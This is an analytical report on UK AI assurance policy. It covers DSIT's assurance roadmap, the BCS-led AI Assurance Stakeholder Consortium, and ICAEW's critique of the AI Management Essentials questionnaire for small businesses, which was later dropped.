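The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) described a market of more than 524 companies, worth about £1 billion in 2024, in which it was hard to tell good assurance from bad. People who did this work could get certificates of competence, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. DSIT considered three ways to improve matters:

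| Option | What someone would check | Main drawback, according to DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Whether an individual has the skills to assure AI | It depends on training and qualifications that are still developing |
| Process certification | Whether a method, such as a bias audit, meets a standard | It is slow and costly, and could suggest agreement on best practice where there is none |
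| Accreditation | Whether an assurance firm is competent and impartial | There are few standards to base it on |

DSIT preferred professionalisation for the near term. It ruled certifying AI products out of scope, but said its plans would complement a product certification scheme if one emerged.

ICAEW's certificates of practice for assessors therefore have a rough equivalent in the government's plans, but its kitemark does not. If the company behind the recruitment tool paid for an assurance report, the supermarket might one day see that a registered professional had written it. If the company didn't pay for a report, no one would have to check the tool. Job applicants would not see a kitemark in either case.

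DSIT had good reason to begin with assessors, since a kitemark is unreliable if the people awarding it are incompetent. DSIT's objections to process certification also apply to ICAEW's scheme. It cited a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, which found that certification took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost. An AI product could change several times while it was being certified.

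The roadmap could still help accountants. DSIT suggested that professional certification might start with AI auditing, which it considered relatively mature. It also named internal audit as a field people could move into AI assurance from, though those who moved would have a lot to learn. DSIT's research with the Turing Institute found that AI auditors need to evaluate a system's wider effects on society, and that those who do technical assessments need deep knowledge of complex AI.

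DSIT also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. In its notice for the September event, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

### The consortium

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to lay the foundations for the new profession. BCS leads it for an initial year. BCS lists the other founding core members as UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall.

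ICAEW is not on the list, and neither is any other accountancy body. It may still be taking part as one of the consortium's observers, whom BCS does not name, or through the consortium's industry advisory group. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK leads that group to represent companies that build, buy and deploy AI. The consortium's vice-chair, BCS chief executive Sharron Gunn, is a chartered accountant. ICAEW has also stayed in touch with those involved. Its July 2026 programme put Mallowah on a panel about building the profession with speakers from BCS, techUK and the Turing Institute.

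The core group includes commercial interests, even though it leaves out accountancy bodies. BSI, which is now helping to define the skills that AI assurance requires, certifies organisations against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and sells a service that tests algorithms and data sets. BCS had called for registration of AI assurance professionals before it took charge of the consortium. The group therefore has a milder form of the conflict that worried ICAEW in the case of technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, and the two independent experts provide some balance.

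For the first year, BCS promises a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering people who follow it, a skills framework, and a list of the information assurers need from their clients. It also promises recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. The consortium has not yet decided whether practitioners should obtain a certificate, usually after training, or join a register after an assessment of their existing skills and experience.

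The code, the framework and the work on information were still in progress in September 2026, according to techUK. That month, BCS deputy president Emma Logan told a conference in Edinburgh that people used the term "AI assurance" in slightly different ways and that career routes were still developing, O'Sullivan reported. There is no sign that the consortium has published any of the promised documents since, though its first year runs until June 2027.

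## What did ICAEW say about the AI Management Essentials tool, and what became of it?

ICAEW told DSIT in January 2025 that the department's AI Management Essentials (AIME) questionnaire was a good idea but that most small businesses would struggle to use it, and asked for improvements. A year later DSIT decided not to publish the tool, and by early December 2026 nothing seemed to have replaced it.

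### Ten sections of questions

DSIT wrote AIME for any organisation that builds, supplies or uses AI, but mainly for start-ups and other small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) with no time to study the longer frameworks. It condensed three of these: the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, and the EU's AI Act. DSIT arranged the questions in ten sections:

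| Group | Sections | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | AI system record, AI policy, fairness | Does the organisation have an AI policy? |
| Managing risks | Impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias mitigation, data protection | Does it monitor all its AI systems for errors and failures? |
| Communication | Issue reporting, third-party communication | Can staff, users and outsiders report concerns? |

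The questions cover only how an organisation manages AI and do not test its products. A company could do well on them and still sell a biased AI product, as it could with ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

The finished version of AIME was to rate each section based on the answers and list recommended actions. DSIT consulted only on the questions and planned to write the rest afterwards. Businesses would use AIME voluntarily and get no certificate for completing it, but DSIT was considering whether to require it of companies that supply AI to the government.

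### Most small businesses buy their AI

ICAEW drew on comments from SMEs that had tried the draft tool. It did not say how many there were or how it found them, so their comments can't show how common each opinion was. A couple had never thought of having an AI policy until they reached the question about it, and were now considering one. Some said the tool could seem daunting, and the SMEs were not convinced that the benefits would justify the effort.

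ICAEW's main criticism was that the tool's questions suited technology businesses, while most SMEs buy AI and know few of its technical terms. It suspected that the questions reflected the people DSIT had consulted earlier. That is plausible, because DSIT had held its SME workshop through techUK, the technology trade association.

Surveys support ICAEW's point about businesses buying AI. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* surveyed 3,500 businesses with at least five employees by telephone in early 2025. Among those using AI to process or write text, by far the most common type of AI, 71% had bought ready-made systems and 14% had developed their own or adapted existing software. A year later, *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) found that over half of nearly 700 firms used AI, but only around one in ten had a system tailored to their operations.

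A buyer would struggle with AIME's first section, on keeping a record of every AI system the business uses. The owner may not know that the accounting software contains AI, or may list a product that is sold as AI but isn't. DSIT had defined "AI systems" as products that use AI models, without defining AI. ICAEW suggested referring to the OECD's definition or the white paper's, even though it had criticised the latter in 2023.

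The section on bias is worse for buyers. One question is whether the business has records of the full extent of the data used to train the AI it buys. A small firm that subscribes to a chatbot will have no such records. If it says so, it skips the next question, which is about due diligence on bias, such as reading the results of the developer's bias audits. The firm could do that without a list of the training data, so the draft directed buyers to skip one of the few checks they could do. ICAEW did not mention this flaw.

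DSIT suggested that a chief technology officer or software engineer might complete the questionnaire, with help from an AI ethics officer or HR manager. ICAEW pointed out that small businesses are unlikely to have such people. Penketh (2025), in *BCS' Response*, recorded a similar objection from Gill Ringland, secretary of the BCS IT Leaders Forum. Ringland said that in many SMEs the chief executive also does the technology and HR jobs, and would give the questionnaire low priority because it was unclear what completing it would achieve.

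### Defining fairness for an invoice reader

To show how a question could fail to serve its purpose, ICAEW gave the example of software that extracts data from invoices. Suppose a plumbing merchant with 12 staff uses such software to enter suppliers' bills into its accounts.

The merchant first has to answer question 3.1, on whether it uses AI that directly affects individuals. It answers yes, because DSIT suggested in a note that systems processing personal data, including "personal identifiers", should count as having a direct impact, and some of the merchant's suppliers are sole traders whose names and addresses are on their invoices. Without the note, the natural answer would be no.

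Question 3.2 is whether the merchant has "clear definitions of fairness" for these systems. The possible answers are "yes, for all", "yes, for some" and "not for any". DSIT's explanation describes fairness as a broad principle found in equality, data protection, consumer and other law, which does not help the merchant define fairness for invoices. The merchant answers "not for any" and skips the rest of the section. It would presumably get a poor rating for fairness and a recommendation to write a definition.

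ICAEW objected that DSIT had set the same requirement for software that handles a few personal details as for software that makes decisions based on protected characteristics, such as race or sex. It wanted the questions to depend on context, and suggested using the Information Commissioner's Office's more detailed definition of fairness.

The objection is sound, although the fault lies mostly in the note to question 3.1, which directs the merchant to 3.2. DSIT encouraged businesses to judge for themselves how direct an impact was, so a confident owner could have answered no. But an owner who is unsure what counts as AI is unlikely to go against the government's list.

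Fairness has some relevance to invoices too, because sole traders who write theirs by hand may get paid late if the software often misreads them. The merchant could easily have answered a question about whether mistakes affect some suppliers more than others.

### Ticking "yes"

Of the 54 questions in the draft, 29 allow only a yes or a no. ICAEW was concerned that such answers show that a process exists but reveal little about its quality. It cited the question on whether a business requests and receives documentation from its AI suppliers. A firm can truthfully tick "yes, always" while asking for the wrong documents, because DSIT gave no guidance on which ones to request. The firm then gets what ICAEW called "a false sense of assurance". Other people might also take a completed questionnaire as proof of compliance with the standards behind it, even though DSIT had written that it was not.

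DSIT did not ask for evidence, so a business could also tick "yes" throughout without having any of the processes. This matters little while only the business sees its answers, because it gains nothing from false ones. But if the government used the answers in procurement, a supplier that honestly reported gaps would look worse than a competitor that claimed to have none.

ICAEW agreed that the requirement would encourage suppliers to manage AI better, but did not accept that a completed questionnaire would show that they did. It repeated its 2023 suggestion that certification might work better for that purpose. It also feared that SMEs would lose contracts to bigger companies with more established processes.

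BCS's specialists disagreed about whether AIME would harm competition. Penketh reported that Alan Brown, a professor of digital economy, thought it was a reasonable baseline that would not, though he expected superficial answers unless procurement teams had the expertise to interpret them. Ringland thought it would harm competition because larger companies could simply claim to meet international standards.

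### The repairs ICAEW wanted

ICAEW wanted AIME to begin with a question about third-party tools, then send developers and users of AI down separate routes. It also asked for two more answer options, "not applicable", which alone would have solved the plumbing merchant's problem, and "I don't know", which would lead to an explanation and suggestions of whom to consult. For businesses that knew what they lacked but not how to fix it, ICAEW proposed templates, examples of good practice and a standard set of questions to put to suppliers. These changes would have been fairly cheap to make.

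ICAEW also wanted a question about the type of model a business uses, which could be anything from a simple regression to a neural network. This would not have made the tool simpler, since few buyers of invoice software could answer it.

ICAEW suggested that suppliers give customers better information by sharing their own completed AIME questionnaires, but this would pass on the same unchecked answers that ICAEW distrusted. It also suggested service auditor reports, as it had in 2022. These would be more reliable but cost more, so a small AI supplier might struggle to afford them. Accountancy firms would earn some of the fees.

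ICAEW thought many SMEs would need a consultant to complete the questionnaire, and asked the government to provide cheaper advice, similar to the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Advisor scheme. It also proposed chartered accountants as advisers, noting that they already advise more than three million UK businesses. The proposal is plainly self-interested, but it is also practical because a small business is far more likely to have an accountant than an AI consultant, though the accountant would first have to learn about AI.

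None of this would help businesses that had never heard of AIME. DSIT planned to model AIME's format on the readiness tool for Cyber Essentials. ICAEW liked the format but cited a 2024 DSIT survey, which found that ten years after Cyber Essentials launched, only about a tenth of organisations were aware of it and a fifth had controls in the five areas it covers.

Awareness of Cyber Essentials has since improved. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 17% of businesses had heard of the scheme and 5% held a certificate. Controls in all five areas were more common, at 24%, so at least 7% of businesses had them without having heard of the scheme. The same could not have been assumed of the practices AIME covered, because firewalls and malware protection often come with a computer, whereas someone has to decide to write an AI policy. ICAEW also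 wanted the government to involve insurers, because some Cyber Essentials certificates come with insurance cover, giving businesses another reason to get certified.

### DSIT drops the tool

DSIT published its decision on 6 February 2026, just over a year after the consultation closed. *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* summarises the 65 responses. The vast majority of respondents considered AIME valuable and its structure sensible, and an overwhelming majority of those who answered on procurement agreed that using AIME in procurement would be a strong incentive. Respondents had mixed views on whether it was too burdensome for SMEs.

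Several other organisations viewed AIME more favourably than ICAEW did. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, called it clear and easy to understand in *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*, but wanted more support for SMEs if the government used it in procurement. The Chartered Governance Institute thought it suitable for organisations at all stages of AI maturity. Responsible AI UK, a research network, considered it a promising starting point but asked for clearer terminology, according to the University of Southampton's *Responsible AI UK Response to the AIME Tool Consultation*.

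The Governance Institute had consulted its members, who are company secretaries and governance professionals, and BCS had convened six specialists. Both groups should find a governance questionnaire easier than a plumbing merchant would. ICAEW's SMEs are therefore better evidence of whether the intended users could cope with the tool, even if there were few of them.

DSIT concluded that AIME's scope was too broad and that one tool could not meet the different needs of organisations of every size and role. It said it would not publish AIME or require it in procurement. It planned guidance in plainer language for SMEs that deploy AI, and said it would explore templates and consider case studies. DSIT's conclusion closely matches ICAEW's main criticism, though many other respondents made similar points.

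ICAEW had asked DSIT to improve the tool and had wanted a version for developers. But the planned guidance doesn't cover developers, and DSIT intends to direct businesses at other stages to other support, such as the existing Bridge AI programme.

DSIT also responded to the complaint that AIME covered what businesses should do but not how to do it. It had always intended to add recommended actions, but left them out of the consultation. DSIT had explained this in the draft, so ICAEW was partly criticising an unfinished product. Still, businesses would have received the recommendations only after answering the questions, so they would not have helped the merchant understand question 3.2.

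ICAEW and DSIT disagreed most clearly over whether the tool should refer to other rules. ICAEW liked the draft's links to data protection and equality law and wanted more guidance linked, including requirements for particular sectors. DSIT thought it inappropriate to link to specific legislation or standards because there are so many and they change so quickly, though it saw possible value in separate guidance for each sector. ICAEW's response had reported that the draft's link to the Information Commissioner's guidance was already broken, which unintentionally supported DSIT's position. But without links, a small business still has to find the rules and work out which apply to it, because UK regulation of AI is spread across sectors.

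DSIT did not respond to the suggestions about cheaper advisers, suppliers' assurance reports or certification. Certification mattered less once AIME was no longer going to count in procurement. DSIT had also set out its plans for assurance in its roadmap five months earlier.

### Waiting for the replacement

DSIT does not appear to have published the new guidance. In June 2026, the consultation page, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool*, listed nothing later than the February response. In a written answer that month (UK Parliament, 2026), a minister responded to an MP's question about cyber security in SMEs adopting AI and whether DSIT planned guidance for smaller businesses. The minister pointed to a technical security standard and said DSIT was using the cyber security survey's findings "to determine if additional guidance is needed". In the survey, only 24% of businesses using, adopting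 or considering AI had cyber security practices to manage its risks.

Small businesses have kept asking for help, and in June the Federation of Small Businesses called for small firms to get AI "model cards", short documents describing what an AI model does and where its limits are (Clark, 2026, *FSB Calls For AI “Model Cards” For Small Firms*). This resembles ICAEW's request for better information from suppliers, though ICAEW had warned that the term "model cards" might mean little to SMEs. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* put awareness of regulatory guidance at 53%, with only 19% finding it clear.

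The government has recently done more to get small businesses to use AI. *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026), published by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade on 1 December, announced free training and discounts from 17 technology and finance companies. One offer is 75% off AI-powered bookkeeping software for a year, so more businesses may soon have an invoice reader to manage.
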